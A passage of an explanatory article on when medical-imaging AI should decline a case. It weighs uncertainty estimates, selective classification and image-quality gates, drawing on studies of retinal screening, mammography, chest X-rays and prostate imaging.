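Some experimental evidence supports this dependence on training. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested whether uncertainty estimates could pick out artificially degraded copies of photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday pictures. A detector they had trained on the same level of degradation performed best, but its advantage disappeared at the next level up. They used this as a test of epistemic uncertainty, whereas de Jong and colleagues count an object that is not visible as an aleatoric problem, though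 they warn that in practice such a picture tends to raise estimates of both kinds of uncertainty.

An inadequate photograph may not produce high uncertainty. Suppose that 10% of patients in a screening programme need a referral and someone takes a photograph with the lens cap on. If the program has learned how often black photographs come from patients who need a referral, it should give a probability of 0.1. Its confidence in "don't refer" is then 0.9, which is above the threshold of 0.7, so it answers. By Chow's rule this is correct, because being wrong one time in ten is less bad than declining every time. But the rule in this form treats a missed disease and an unnecessary referral as equally bad, and the answer reflects only how common the disease is. A separate quality check could catch such a photograph before the program answers.

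### Can the two uncertainties be separated in practice?

Mucsányi and colleagues compared 19 methods of estimating uncertainty, 12 of which allow the split described above. For these 12, they checked whether the aleatoric and epistemic estimates ranked the ImageNet photographs in a similar order. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.78 and 0.99. A photograph with a high value for one nearly always had a high value for the other, so the second estimate added little.

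A high correlation is not necessarily a failure, however, because pictures that are hard to read may also be rare in the training data, in which case the true uncertainties rise together. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this could explain a correlation of at most 0.45 on ImageNet. Paplhám and colleagues estimated the correlation between the true uncertainties at 0.87 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They used about 50 human labels for each picture as the standard.

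*Position* (2026) describes a test of whether noisy data cause the link. The researchers swapped a growing share of the cat and dog labels in the CIFAR-10 training data, up to 50%. This raised the aleatoric estimates and lowered accuracy, but pictures with higher aleatoric estimates still had higher epistemic ones at every level of swapping. The researchers conclude that the link is intrinsic to the model. This conclusion goes a little far, because the pictures themselves stayed the same and some may have had both kinds of uncertainty from the start.

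de Jong and colleagues ran a more informative test, in which they changed one source of uncertainty at a time. To change epistemic uncertainty, they varied the amount of training data. To change aleatoric uncertainty, they shuffled some of the labels. Each estimate should follow its own kind of change and ignore the other. The results below are for an ensemble that they trained from scratch on ImageNet, and show how strongly each estimate correlated with the resulting changes in accuracy.

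| Estimate | When the amount of data changed | When the label noise changed |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | 0.974 (ideal: 1) | 0.015 (ideal: 0) |
| Aleatoric | 0.947 (ideal: 0) | 0.999 (ideal: 1) |

The epistemic estimate behaved almost perfectly, but the aleatoric estimate did not, because it followed the amount of data nearly as closely as it followed the label noise. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a method for calibrating ensembles, reports better results for both. As the training data grew, its epistemic estimates fell on all six datasets with one version of the method and on five with another, while its aleatoric estimates usually showed no systematic fall.

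These successes may not extend to classifiers built by adapting a network already trained on everyday photographs, as medical classifiers often are. When de Jong and colleagues adapted such networks to CIFAR-10, each estimate followed the wrong kind of change with a correlation of at least 0.90. They also caution that their test concerns averages over datasets. An epistemic estimate that falls on average as data accumulate could still be wrong about the photograph a nurse has just taken.

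Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, compared uncertainty estimates with the true values case by case. To calculate the true values, they took inputs from 13 real tables of data but generated the outcomes from known distributions of functions with known noise. Across 312 tasks, the correlation between estimate and truth ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty, depending on which of 17 methods they used. The true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties were also correlated with each other, at 0.42 by one common definition. After allowing for that, Wizgall and colleagues judged the mixing of the two estimates less severe than Mucsányi and colleagues had reported. But methods with little excess mixing did not necessarily give accurate estimates. All the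 tasks involved predicting a number from a table, so the figures may differ for images.

The same researchers also trained the methods on white wines and tested whether epistemic uncertainty was higher for red ones. Many methods did this easily when the test included all the wines, because most reds are chemically far from the whites. The researchers then selected reds that were no further from the training data than the whites but had unusual combinations of features. Ensembles of neural networks did best on these, but they ranked a red above a white only about 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The two methods with the best epistemic estimates overall did barely better than chance. By analogy, a program that notices a black photograph may not notice a slightly out-of-focus one.

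Separate estimates have not yet proved very useful for deciding when to decline. Paplhám and colleagues tested 14 methods and identified two image datasets on which total error and avoidable error differed clearly enough that separate estimates could help. They measured how far each method fell short of the best possible trade-offs between coverage and the two kinds of error. For the median method, combining both estimates reduced the shortfall by only 4% on one dataset and 9% on the other, compared with using the better estimate alone. They add that most current datasets can't show whether a separation works, because ranking the cases by total error and by avoidable error gives results that are too similar.

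Human disagreement is also a doubtful standard for aleatoric uncertainty if the aim is to choose a next step. CIFAR-10 pictures measure 32 by 32 pixels, and people who disagree about whether one shows a cat or a dog would probably agree if they had the full-size photograph. The benchmark treats their disagreement as irreducible, but many of these pictures are inadequate inputs by the better-input test.

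### The selective-classification gap

Other researchers look for the causes of error in a whole system instead of in a single case. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) compare a system with an ideal one that has the same overall accuracy but ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. If the model is right 70% of the time, the ideal system makes no errors until coverage passes 70%, and beyond that its accuracy is 0.7 divided by the coverage. The selective-classification gap is the difference between the ideal and actual accuracy at the same coverage. In the example of the ten photographs, the program made one error in seven at 70% coverage, a gap of about 14 percentage points. At 80% coverage, the ideal accuracy was 87.5% and the program's was 75%, a gap of 12.5 points.

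Rabanser and Papernot derive an upper limit on the gap from the sum of five terms:

- Bayes noise, from cases whose input does not determine the answer
- approximation error, from a model that is too limited for the task
- ranking error, from confidence scores that put cases in the wrong order
- statistical noise, from a limited number of test cases
- a remainder for imperfect training and for new data that differ from the training data

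In their experiments, the gap was larger for pictures on which human labellers disagreed and for smaller networks. It grew as they corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures more heavily, and it also appeared when a cancer-detection model received tissue images from a different hospital. Mucsányi and colleagues also found that confidence became less reliable on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, but on ImageNet it separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as before, even when accuracy dropped below 25%. They suggest that ImageNet's wider range of training pictures may explain the difference.

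Calibration did little to close the gap. A calibrated score of 0.8 means the system is right on 80% of the cases with that score, which is useful for applying Chow's rule. But an adjustment that keeps the cases in the same order doesn't change which ones the system declines at a given coverage. Temperature scaling, a standard adjustment that barely changes the order, improved calibration on CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) without much effect on the gap. Ensembles of five networks reduced the gap most, because averaging their predictions reorders the cases.

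The five terms resemble reasons for declining, but a developer can use them more easily than a nurse can. They can help the developer choose between cleaner labels, a larger model and more varied training data. But the terms are averages, and Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that they interact, so it is hard to attribute the gap to one cause. Blur also has no term of its own. It contributes to Bayes noise if the training data included similar blur, and to the remainder otherwise.

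### Results from mammography

In a study published in *Radiology* in August 2025, Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands tested declining on the basis of uncertainty in breast screening. In their retrospective simulation, the AI system decided alone whether to recall a woman if it was certain, and two radiologists read the mammogram if it was not. The system was certain about 38% of examinations, according to *AI Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), an account by RSNA, the radiology society that publishes the journal. The strategy would have recalled 23.6 women per 1,000 and detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000, compared with 23.9 and 6.7 under standard double reading.

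The uncertainty measure identified the less reliable results. The system's AUC, the chance that it scores a mammogram with cancer above one without, was 0.96 when it was certain and 0.87 when it was uncertain. The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI Approach With Uncertainty Quantification for Mammography Reading* reports that the best of the eight measures compared was based on the mean probability of malignancy for one suspicious region. Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* identifies this measure as the entropy of the mean. This corresponds to the total uncertainty in the ensemble formula, before any split into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

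It is not surprising that a merged score did best, since every uncertain mammogram had the same next step. Having two radiologists read the mammogram is sensible when the model is limited, but it may not help when the image is poor. In *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, Verboom told Allegretto that radiologists also made more mistakes on examinations where the AI was more uncertain. At least some of these mammograms were therefore hard for human readers too, whether because of the image or the tissue. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result, so their mammograms were more likely to need the extra reading. *AI-Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* reports that all the data came from one screening unit and one manufacturer's equipment.

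A newer system also declines without showing why. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a system that Kim, Kim, Bahl and Do presented at the 2026 RSNA conference. It sorts its results into zones for reliable positive predictions, reliable negative predictions and uncertain cases. Mean sensitivity, the share of cancers found, was 95% with this guidance (93% in the article's summary), compared with 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI. Specificity and overall AUC did not differ significantly, and Bahl called for larger studies with more readers. In the uncertain zone, the system advises radiologists to rely on their own assessment. That is reasonable if the mammogram is adequate, but if the patient moved during the exposure, the radiologist needs another image.

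## How does an image-quality gate work?

A quality gate is a separate step that checks whether an image is good enough before the diagnostic model receives it. For example, it could stop a black photograph taken with the lens cap on. It also gives a clearer reason for declining than a confidence score can. Because the gate assesses only the image, a rejection means that it classified the input as inadequate, and the obvious next step is to get a better image.

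A gate can reject photographs that a specialist could read, or accept photographs that nobody could. Making the gate stricter makes the first error more likely and the second less likely.

### The two parts of IDx-DR

IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, screens for diabetic retinopathy in primary care clinics. In 2018 it became the first AI system that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes its two core algorithms, one for image quality and one for diagnosis.

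The quality algorithm uses several independent detectors to check that the photographs show the right area of the retina and that focus, colour balance and exposure are good enough. It assesses a set of four photographs in seconds. If the set is not good enough for a diagnosis, the algorithm reports whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality. The person at the camera can then re-aim it or ask the patient to look in another direction if the field of view is wrong, or refocus or widen the pupil if the image quality is poor.

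The diagnostic algorithm receives only sets that have passed. It has separate detectors for typical signs of the disease, including microaneurysms, haemorrhages and exudates (fatty deposits from leaking vessels). The developers trained these detectors on more than a million small patches of retinal images. Another machine-learning model combines the detectors' outputs to determine whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy. US guidelines recommend a yearly check for people with no disease or mild disease, and evaluation for possible treatment for people with more severe disease.

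### One patient's visit

Suppose a woman with diabetes and a slight cataract attends one of the ten clinics in the trial. The operator already worked there but had never photographed an eye before a four-hour training course. He takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc and one on the fovea (the point of sharpest vision), and submits all four. The output is "insufficient quality", so he tries again, and then a third time.

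After three failed attempts, the operator gives the patient eye drops to widen the pupils, waits until both measure at least 5 millimetres across or 30 minutes have passed, and then has up to three more attempts. As soon as a set of images passes, the diagnostic algorithm returns a result. If the sixth set fails too, the final output is "insufficient quality".

In the trial, 819 of the 852 participants who also had a completed reference grading received a disease result (96.1%), and the other 33 did not. Most of the 819 needed only one attempt:

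| Attempt | Pupils | Share of the 819 who got their result at this attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Natural | 64.7% |
| 2 | Natural | 8.5% |
| 3 | Natural | 3.2% |
| 4 | Widened with drops | 19.7% |
| 5 | Widened with drops | 3.4% |
| 6 | Widened with drops | 0.5% |

So 23.6% of them needed the drops. The table also shows that the drops achieved much more than simple repetition. About 322 people had no usable set after the first attempt, and a second attempt under the same conditions succeeded for about 70 of them (22%). A third succeeded for about 26 of the remaining 252 (10%). The first attempt with drops then succeeded for about 161 of the remaining 226 (71%), although only the most difficult eyes were left. A retake is much more likely to help if the operator changes whatever spoiled the first picture. As Abràmoff and colleagues expected, people with cataracts needed more attempts and more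 often needed drops.

### Google's system in Thai clinics

A gate is less useful if nobody can act on its rejections. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied how nurses at 11 Thai clinics began using Google's retinal screening system. They visited regularly over eight months to watch eye screenings and interview the nurses.

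Thailand has about 4.5 million patients for only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Before the AI system arrived, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the photographs to a specialist elsewhere. Most nurses felt able to tell whether an eye showed disease but not how severe it was. They typically emailed normal-looking photographs in batches covering several weeks and received the results one to two weeks later. Some sent worrying ones by instant message and usually got an answer within days. The process could take up to 10 weeks, while the AI system could in principle give a result in less than 10 minutes.

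Google trained the system on high-quality scans and designed it to reject any image below a quality threshold. It rejected more than a fifth of the images nurses took while photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Beede and colleagues describe a tension between the model's quality thresholds and the images that clinics with limited resources can produce.

Patients whose photographs failed had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was a burden for anyone who had no car or could not easily take time off work. The nurses were frustrated, especially when they believed a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye and the appointment was unnecessary. They sometimes wasted time retaking or editing the picture.

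Slow internet connections were a separate problem from the gate, but they made every retake slower. Each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only 10 of them in the first two hours.

When the system accepted the photographs, it helped nurses identify positive cases at once and refer patients sooner. Several nurses also hoped its results would support their own readings, which doctors tended to dismiss. "They don't believe us," one said. Beede told MIT Technology Review about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool.

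Many of these rejections may have been correct because the photographs were poor, but they led to a journey instead of a better photograph. In the IDx-DR trial, patients received eye drops after a third rejection, and this usually solved the problem within the same visit. A Thai nurse in a badly lit room could only take another badly lit picture. The researchers changed the protocol so that specialists looked at rejected photographs before anyone travelled, which could prevent unnecessary journeys but didn't improve the photographs. Google's team was also considering training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases and adjusting the model to handle imperfect images.

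The study was mainly about people's experience, and its rejection rate is a share of images, not patients. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a larger study of a deep-learning system in Thailand's national screening programme, included 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. It reports that 31.5% received a referral, but that figure combines retinopathy, macular oedema, poor vision and ungradable images. A health ministry could use it to plan specialist appointments, but not to decide whether the clinics need better lighting, because it doesn't show how many referrals were for ungradable images.

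### Rejection rates in later studies

IDx-DR now has a version for a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one photograph of each eye instead of two and captures a smaller area at lower contrast. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of this version that enrolled 626 people at eight primary care sites. The system gave a result for 95.8% of participants and 90.6% of eyes, and 15.5% of eyes needed drops. If an eye's photograph was not good enough, the system output a referral to an eye care provider, which protects the patient but doesn't show that the photograph was the problem.

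Rejections were far more common in a German study that used no drops. Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI-based screening with real-world data*, ran the original IDx-DR on photographs of 1,716 patients at a specialised diabetes centre. The losses had three causes:

- For 98 patients (5.7%), staff could not get any image.
- For 35 patients (2.1%), they had some photographs but not the four that IDx-DR requires.
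- For 438 patients (25.5%), the set was complete but IDx-DR rejected its quality.

Only 1,145 patients (66.7%) received a result. The quality algorithm was responsible for only 438 of those who did not, so its rejection rate was below 33%. The requirement for four photographs can exclude someone who has only one eye, however sharp the pictures are.

Poschkamp and colleagues attribute the many unusable images to undilated pupils, and results from the 2018 trial support this explanation. Without eye drops, about 226 of the trial's 852 participants (27%) would have had no result. In the German study, IDx-DR rejected 438 of the 1,583 complete sets (28%). These percentages are close partly by luck, because the two groups of patients differed in other ways. Still, the lack of eye drops could explain most of the gap between 4% in the trial and 25.5% in Germany, without any change in the software.

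The German researchers also ran a second program, RetCAD, on the same photographs. It accepts between one and eight images per eye and gives each image a quality score from 0 to 100. If the score is below 25, it marks the image as not analysable and suggests a referral, but still gives a disease severity score. RetCAD flagged at least one eye in 120 patients (7.0%), far fewer than the 438 whom IDx-DR turned away. The clinic can use or ignore the severity score, but busy staff may read it and overlook the warning.

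In Denmark, a gate failed by letting everything through. Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026), in *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, tested a program called RetinaLyze at ten general practices, again without drops. The program counts red lesions and shows green for none, yellow for a few and red for more than three. Grey means that the image quality is insufficient. It never showed grey during the study, yet two specialists who checked the photographs afterwards classed 68 of them (18.6%) as ungradable. (This includes photographs on which the two disagreed.)

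As a second safeguard, staff at the practices were trained to judge each photograph themselves and retake poor ones. The camera showed each new picture for only two seconds, after which staff had to reopen it for a closer look. But staff also knew that the software was supposed to detect poor images, and a few relied on it entirely, so the automatic gate may have made the human check less careful.

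The study's accuracy analysis included 62 ungradable images, and RetinaLyze gave 58 of them a green result (94%), compared with 233 of the 274 gradable ones (85%). A program that looks for red spots would be expected to do this, since blur hides them. Two of the 58 green results were for eyes with retinopathy. When the researchers left out the ungradable images, sensitivity rose from 73.7% to 80.0%, but only 19 eyes in the whole analysis had the disease, so the improvement could easily be due to chance.

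| System and setting | Rejected for poor quality | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, US trial | 3.9% of participants | Up to six attempts, with drops after the third |
| Google's system, Thailand | More than 20% of images | Busy clinics, often in poor light |
| Handheld version of IDx-DR, US trial | No result for 4.2% of participants and 9.4% of eyes | Drops for 15.5% of eyes |
| IDx-DR, Germany | 25.5% of patients | No drops; another 7.8% had missing photographs |
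| RetCAD, Germany | 7.0% of patients, but with a severity score | No drops; another 5.7% had no photographs |
| RetinaLyze, Denmark | None | No drops; specialists judged 18.6% of images ungradable |

A low rejection rate can mean good photographs or a lenient gate. Staff in the 2018 trial worked hard to get good photographs, whereas the Danish program accepted poor ones. Rates per eye, per image and per patient are also not directly comparable, because one bad photograph can leave a patient without a result.

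### A quality check for chest X-rays

Gates can also check images other than eye photographs. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoQC, a free set of tools developed and tested on 21,862 chest X-rays from 39 centres in seven countries. Its main purpose is to clean up collections of X-rays before developers train a model on them. Otherwise, the model can learn to rely on incidental features, such as text on the image or the patient's position, instead of signs of disease.

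AutoQC has four stages, each of which standardises the image for the next and marks unsuitable X-rays for review or exclusion. Its tools even out differences in brightness and contrast between manufacturers, remove text, crop empty borders, correct rotation, check the image's proportions and score its quality. They work from the image because the information stored with it is unreliable. The description in the file gave the direction of the X-ray in only 56.5% of cases, and 2.9% of those descriptions would have caused a side view to be labelled as frontal.

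Some of the tools worked very well, including the text remover, which cleared all the writing from 88.5% of images. Another 8.9% had none to remove. The quality score was much less reliable. On X-rays from collections that the researchers had not used for development, it wrongly flagged only about 3 in 100 good images (a specificity of 96.7%) but missed about two thirds of the poor ones (a sensitivity of 34.0%).

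Nearly all the misses occurred because the score did not respond to scratches or missing pixels, which were particularly common in one of the test collections. When Selby and colleagues excluded images with these defects, sensitivity rose to 100%, as the tool found every image with blur, low contrast, excessive sharpness or large blank margins. A gate's sensitivity can therefore depend heavily on whether the images have the defects its developers had in mind. The 100% figure applies to a hospital whose images have only the faults the tool detects, while a hospital with scratched images should expect something closer to 34%. A hospital may not know in advance which group it belongs to.

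AutoQC also differs from IDx-DR's gate in its timing. It usually examines an X-ray after the patient has gone home, so the choice is to keep or discard the image. *Towards Automated Quality Assurance* (2026) notes that radiography staff typically discover poor positioning or exposure only after taking the image. It suggests that flagging such images before they enter the hospital's archive may save time and reduce patients' exposure to radiation. Other developers have built models for use at the X-ray machine. According to Health Imaging's *Radiologists develop point-of-care AI for chest X-rays*, one group's models separate good images from poor ones and identify what is wrong, so that staff can repeat the X-ray immediately. An unnecessary retake is more serious in radiography than in retinal photography because it exposes the patient to more radiation.

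### Images that pass

A photograph can pass every quality check and still lack the information needed for the diagnosis. In the trial of the handheld camera, the AI system missed 14 of 60 eyes with sight-threatening disease, even though the photographs of all 14 had passed the gate. Expert readers who graded the same photographs also missed all 14. Only specialists with wider, stereoscopic photographs and cross-sectional scans could see the disease, so the original photographs were inadequate by the better-input test.

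Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the misses mainly to lesions outside the area that the handheld camera captures. But 12 of the 14 were cases of macular oedema, so the lack of depth in a flat photograph probably mattered too. Retaking the photographs with the same camera would not have solved either problem. A gate can check whether a photograph meets the camera's usual standard, but not whether that standard is high enough for a particular eye.

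Hard cases also pass the quality gate, as they should. The photograph with the disputed red dot, for example, is sharp and well exposed. But IDx-DR's diagnostic algorithm has no output for "uncertain", so the clinic receives a definite answer for every patient whose photographs pass. Of the 819 such participants in the 2018 trial, the algorithm missed 25 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy and wrongly flagged 65 of the 621 who did not. Not all of these 90 were hard cases, since the reference readers again had wider photographs.

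The trial also included people with signs of other eye conditions. Eleven had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the algorithm reported retinopathy in five of them and none in the other six. Twenty-six had deposits under the retina or wasting of its pigment layer, which can indicate macular degeneration, and the algorithm reported retinopathy in 13 of them. These numbers are small, and some of these people may also have had retinopathy. But the algorithm could not report that a photograph showed something it had not been designed to assess.

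Poschkamp and colleagues argue that programs should report their diagnostic certainty as well as image quality, because a quality check determines only whether a program should attempt a diagnosis, not how reliable that diagnosis will be. Without a measure of certainty, a program that receives a sharp photograph of the disputed dot has to guess, and the nurse who reads the result cannot tell that it did.

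## Is an image inadequate in itself, or only for a given reader?

A specialist can sometimes read a photograph that software has rejected, in which case "poor image" partly describes the software. This challenges the distinction between inadequate inputs and hard cases, which assumes that we can judge an input independently of its reader. If we can't, calling an input inadequate may only describe a limitation of the model.

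### People and software disagree in both directions

*Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a review of 18 studies by Tran, Estevez and colleagues (2025), cites one in which software rated 36% of images ungradable and an ophthalmologist rated 16% ungradable. That study tested a program called EyeArt on 75 patients in German general practices. Its percentages appear to be shares of patients, not images, which would mean that the software rejected 27 patients' photographs and the human graders rejected 12.

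The disagreement affected patients, since the software would have referred 31 of them, 72% more than the graders' 18. The graders found disease in 6 patients, so their 18 referrals are probably these 6 plus the 12 with ungradable photographs. By the same reasoning, only 4 of the software's 31 referrals were for suspected disease. All the extra referrals would then come from its stricter standard for image quality.

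A retinal camera made by Verily, a health technology company, was also stricter than the specialists. It scores each photograph and requests another if the score is below a fixed cut-off. *Performance of a Retinal Imaging Camera With On-Device Intelligence for Primary Care* (Silvestrini, Lui and colleagues, 2025) compared these requests with the majority verdict of three ophthalmologists on 343 photographs. The camera requested retakes of 50, but the ophthalmologists could grade 30 of those. They could grade all but 1 of the 293 it accepted.

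In India, the software was the more lenient side. Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, installed a program at a health centre in Punjab and compared its judgements with those of human graders for 686 eyes:

| | Graders: gradable | Graders: ungradable |
|---|---|---|
| Program: gradable | 636 | 46 |
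| Program: ungradable | 0 | 4 |

Duggal and colleagues report a specificity of 8% for the program's gradability decisions. Because "gradable" counts as the positive result, this means the program rejected 4 of the 50 eyes that the graders rejected. The program and the graders agreed on 640 eyes (93%), but a program that accepted every eye would have agreed with the graders on 636. The reported kappa is 0.69, but the counts in the table give only about 0.14, which is little better than chance.

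The 8% also doesn't prove that the program was wrong about the other 46 eyes, because it assumes the graders were right. They called a photograph gradable if at least 80% of it was visible and they could follow the blood vessels clearly to the third branch, a rule based on what a person can see. Of the 50 eyes they rejected, 21 had a cataract, and the program accepted all 21. If it could find lesions through a cataract, it was right to accept them. The study can't show whether it could, because the reference diagnoses came from graders looking at the same photographs, and they had declined to read these.

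### Could the software read what people could not?

To find out whether an image is inadequate in itself or only for a given reader, researchers need a diagnosis that doesn't come from the disputed photograph. The Danish trial of RetinaLyze, the program that never rejected an image, had one because every patient also went to an ophthalmology practice for new photographs with eye drops. By Krogh and colleagues' figures, the program's result matched the specialists' diagnosis for 58 of the 62 photographs that people had judged ungradable. This doesn't show that the program could read them, because 58 of the 62 eyes had no retinopathy, and a program that labelled every eye free of the disease would have done equally well. RetinaLyze found retinopathy in two of the four affected eyes, but four eyes are too few to draw a conclusion from.

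Nobody has the equivalent figures for the patients in Germany whom only EyeArt rejected. A quality gate may reject photographs that the diagnostic model behind it could have read correctly. Developers could check by running the model on rejected photographs and comparing its results with those of a separate examination.

People also disagree with one another. The two specialists who checked image quality in the Danish trial gave the same verdict on 89.2% of photographs, with a kappa of 0.53. They used a three-point scale on which photographs with minor flaws scored 2 and still counted as gradable. The Liberian study, *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, also used three grades but accepted only grade 1. A photograph with a small flaw could plausibly pass in Denmark and fail in Liberia, though the two scales may define their middle grade differently.

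Programs also differ in which photographs they reject, not only in how many. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* excluded 84 patients because IDx-DR rejected their photographs, then 21 more because RetCAD did, and finally 2 because human graders did. These numbers can't be used to rank the three by strictness, since each step included only the patients left from the step before. But they do show that RetCAD rejected photographs that IDx-DR had accepted, even though IDx-DR rejected photographs from far more patients at the German diabetes centre.

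### Fidelity and usefulness

The "quality" of an image can mean its fidelity, or how accurately it represents what was in front of the camera, or its usefulness for a particular purpose, and the two are easy to confuse. A sharp photograph of the wrong part of the retina is faithful but useless for finding disease at the centre. A scratch across one corner makes a photograph less faithful, but it may still be useful.

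Biometrics, the automatic recognition of people from their faces, fingerprints or irises, has an international standard for this, ISO/IEC 29794-1. The current edition is from ISO/IEC (2024), two bodies that publish technical standards jointly. The final draft of that edition, which ISO/IEC issued in 2023, defines quality as the degree to which a sample meets the requirements of its intended application. It then separates three aspects:

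- Fidelity is how well the sample represents its source.
- Character covers features of the source that nobody can control during capture, such as scars or a droopy eyelid.
- Utility is how far the sample supports recognition, and depends on both of the others.

A perfect scan of a badly scarred fingertip has high fidelity but may have low utility. A cataract causes a similar problem in retinal photography, since the operator can refocus the camera but can't remove the cataract.

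The standard also describes how to test a quality score. Testers discard the samples with the lowest scores and plot the system's error rate against the percentage discarded, much as one would plot selective risk against coverage. One such error is a false non-match, in which the system fails to recognise two samples from the same person. If the score tracks utility well, the error rate drops after only a few discards.

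This test evaluates the score against the errors of one recognition system. A different system might make errors on different samples, and the same score would then perform worse. *Quality Measures in Biometric Systems* (2021) describes quality measures as usually tied to a particular recognition algorithm or class of algorithms, and *Face Image Quality Assessment* (2020), a survey, reaches the same conclusion for faces. Quality in this field therefore normally depends on the reader. The standard doesn't cover how useful a sample is to human examiners.

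### Task amenability

Saeed, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained software to judge the quality of medical images from another program's mistakes. In *Learning image quality assessment by reinforcing task amenable data selection*, they call this quality task amenability, meaning how useful an image is for a specific task.

Their method trains two neural networks together. The task predictor performs the medical task, such as outlining an organ. The controller gives each image *x* a quality score *h*(*x*) between 0 and 1. Both networks try to reduce the weighted error, which is the average of

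*h*(*x*) × (the predictor's error on *x*).

The predictor lowers the weighted error by getting better at the task, especially on images with high scores, while the controller lowers the scores of images on which the predictor does badly. Suppose the errors on three images are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. With a score of 1 for each, the average weighted error is 0.4. If the controller lowers the third score to 0.1, the average falls to 0.13. The controller could get the error to 0 by giving every image a score of 0, so the method requires the average score to stay above a fixed minimum. In practice, the controller learns by reinforcement. It selects images and receives a reward that depends on how well the predictor performs on a separate set.

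Saeed and colleagues tested the method on two tasks, using 6,712 ultrasound images from 259 patients. Accuracy at detecting whether the prostate was visible rose from 0.90 to 0.94 when the controller discarded the worst 5% of images. For outlining the prostate, the Dice score, which measures the overlap between two outlines on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.82 to 0.89 when the controller discarded 15%. An image can be good enough for one task and not the other, for example if the prostate is clearly visible but its edge is not.

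The controllers' rejections only partly matched human judgement. One version used images that people had already labelled as good, and its rejections for the outlining task agreed with the human labels with a kappa of 0.63. Another version used no human quality labels and had a kappa of only 0.48. The Dice score was 0.89 with either version, so two partly different criteria for a "poor image" worked equally well for the same task.

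A later paper on the method, *Adaptable image quality assessment using meta-reinforcement learning of task amenability* (2021), acknowledges that the score inevitably depends on the task predictor and the labelled data behind it. This is useful if the aim is to reduce that predictor's errors. But the controller also gives a low score to any image the predictor gets wrong, including a flawless image of a difficult case. If quality means only usefulness to a given reader, an image counts as poor whenever that reader finds the case hard.

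### Separating defects from difficult cases

Saeed, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Image quality assessment by overlapping task-specific and task-agnostic measures*, tried to solve this problem by adding a second score that ignores the medical task and is closer to a measure of fidelity. They trained another controller alongside a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Random noise and unusual artifacts are hard to rebuild, so images that contain them get a low score.

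The new task was outlining tumours on magnetic resonance images of the prostate, which is difficult for radiologists too. Without any rejections, the Dice score was 0.354. Rejecting the 10% of images with the lowest general quality raised it only to 0.367, while rejecting the 10% with the lowest task-specific quality raised it to 0.415. The two sets of rejected images overlapped hardly more than they would by chance (kappa below 0.001). Evidently, many visible defects did little harm, and errors often came from images with no obvious defect.

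Using both scores gives four combinations:

| General quality | Task-specific quality | Typical example | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Grain or distortion over the tumour | Repeat the scan |
| High | Low | Small tumour with little contrast | Second radiologist or biopsy |
| Low | High | Distortion far from the tumour | Use the image |
| High | High | Clear image, visible tumour | Use the image |

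The first two rows roughly correspond to the distinction between an inadequate input and a hard case. Scoring only usefulness would merge them, and scoring only fidelity would lead to unnecessary repeats for the third row. Saeed and colleagues also trained a controller on a weighted mixture of both scores. With 90% of the weight on the task, it ranked their examples of harmful defects lowest, below the difficult cases.

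The evidence that this works in practice is still slight. The ranking comes from a small number of example images, and one of the supposedly difficult cases turned out to have misaligned scans. An experienced radiologist reviewed 20 cases without seeing the scores. Of the 12 that the general score had marked as low quality, the radiologist found significant problems in 3, minor ones in 6 and little wrong with the other 3. Nobody tested this directly by repeating a scan to see whether a better image would have helped.

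### The threshold is a choice about error

No photograph is perfectly faithful, so even a pure measure of fidelity needs a cut-off. The biometric standard deliberately sets no minimum score. RetCAD's cut-off is 25 out of 100, so a photograph with a score of 30 passes. If the developers raised the cut-off to 35, the same photograph would count as inadequate.

The results for the prostate scans show what a stricter cut-off buys. These are the Dice scores for the task-specific controller on 128 test patients:

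| Share rejected | Patients rejected (approximate) | Dice score for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.375 |
| 5% | 6 | 0.397 |
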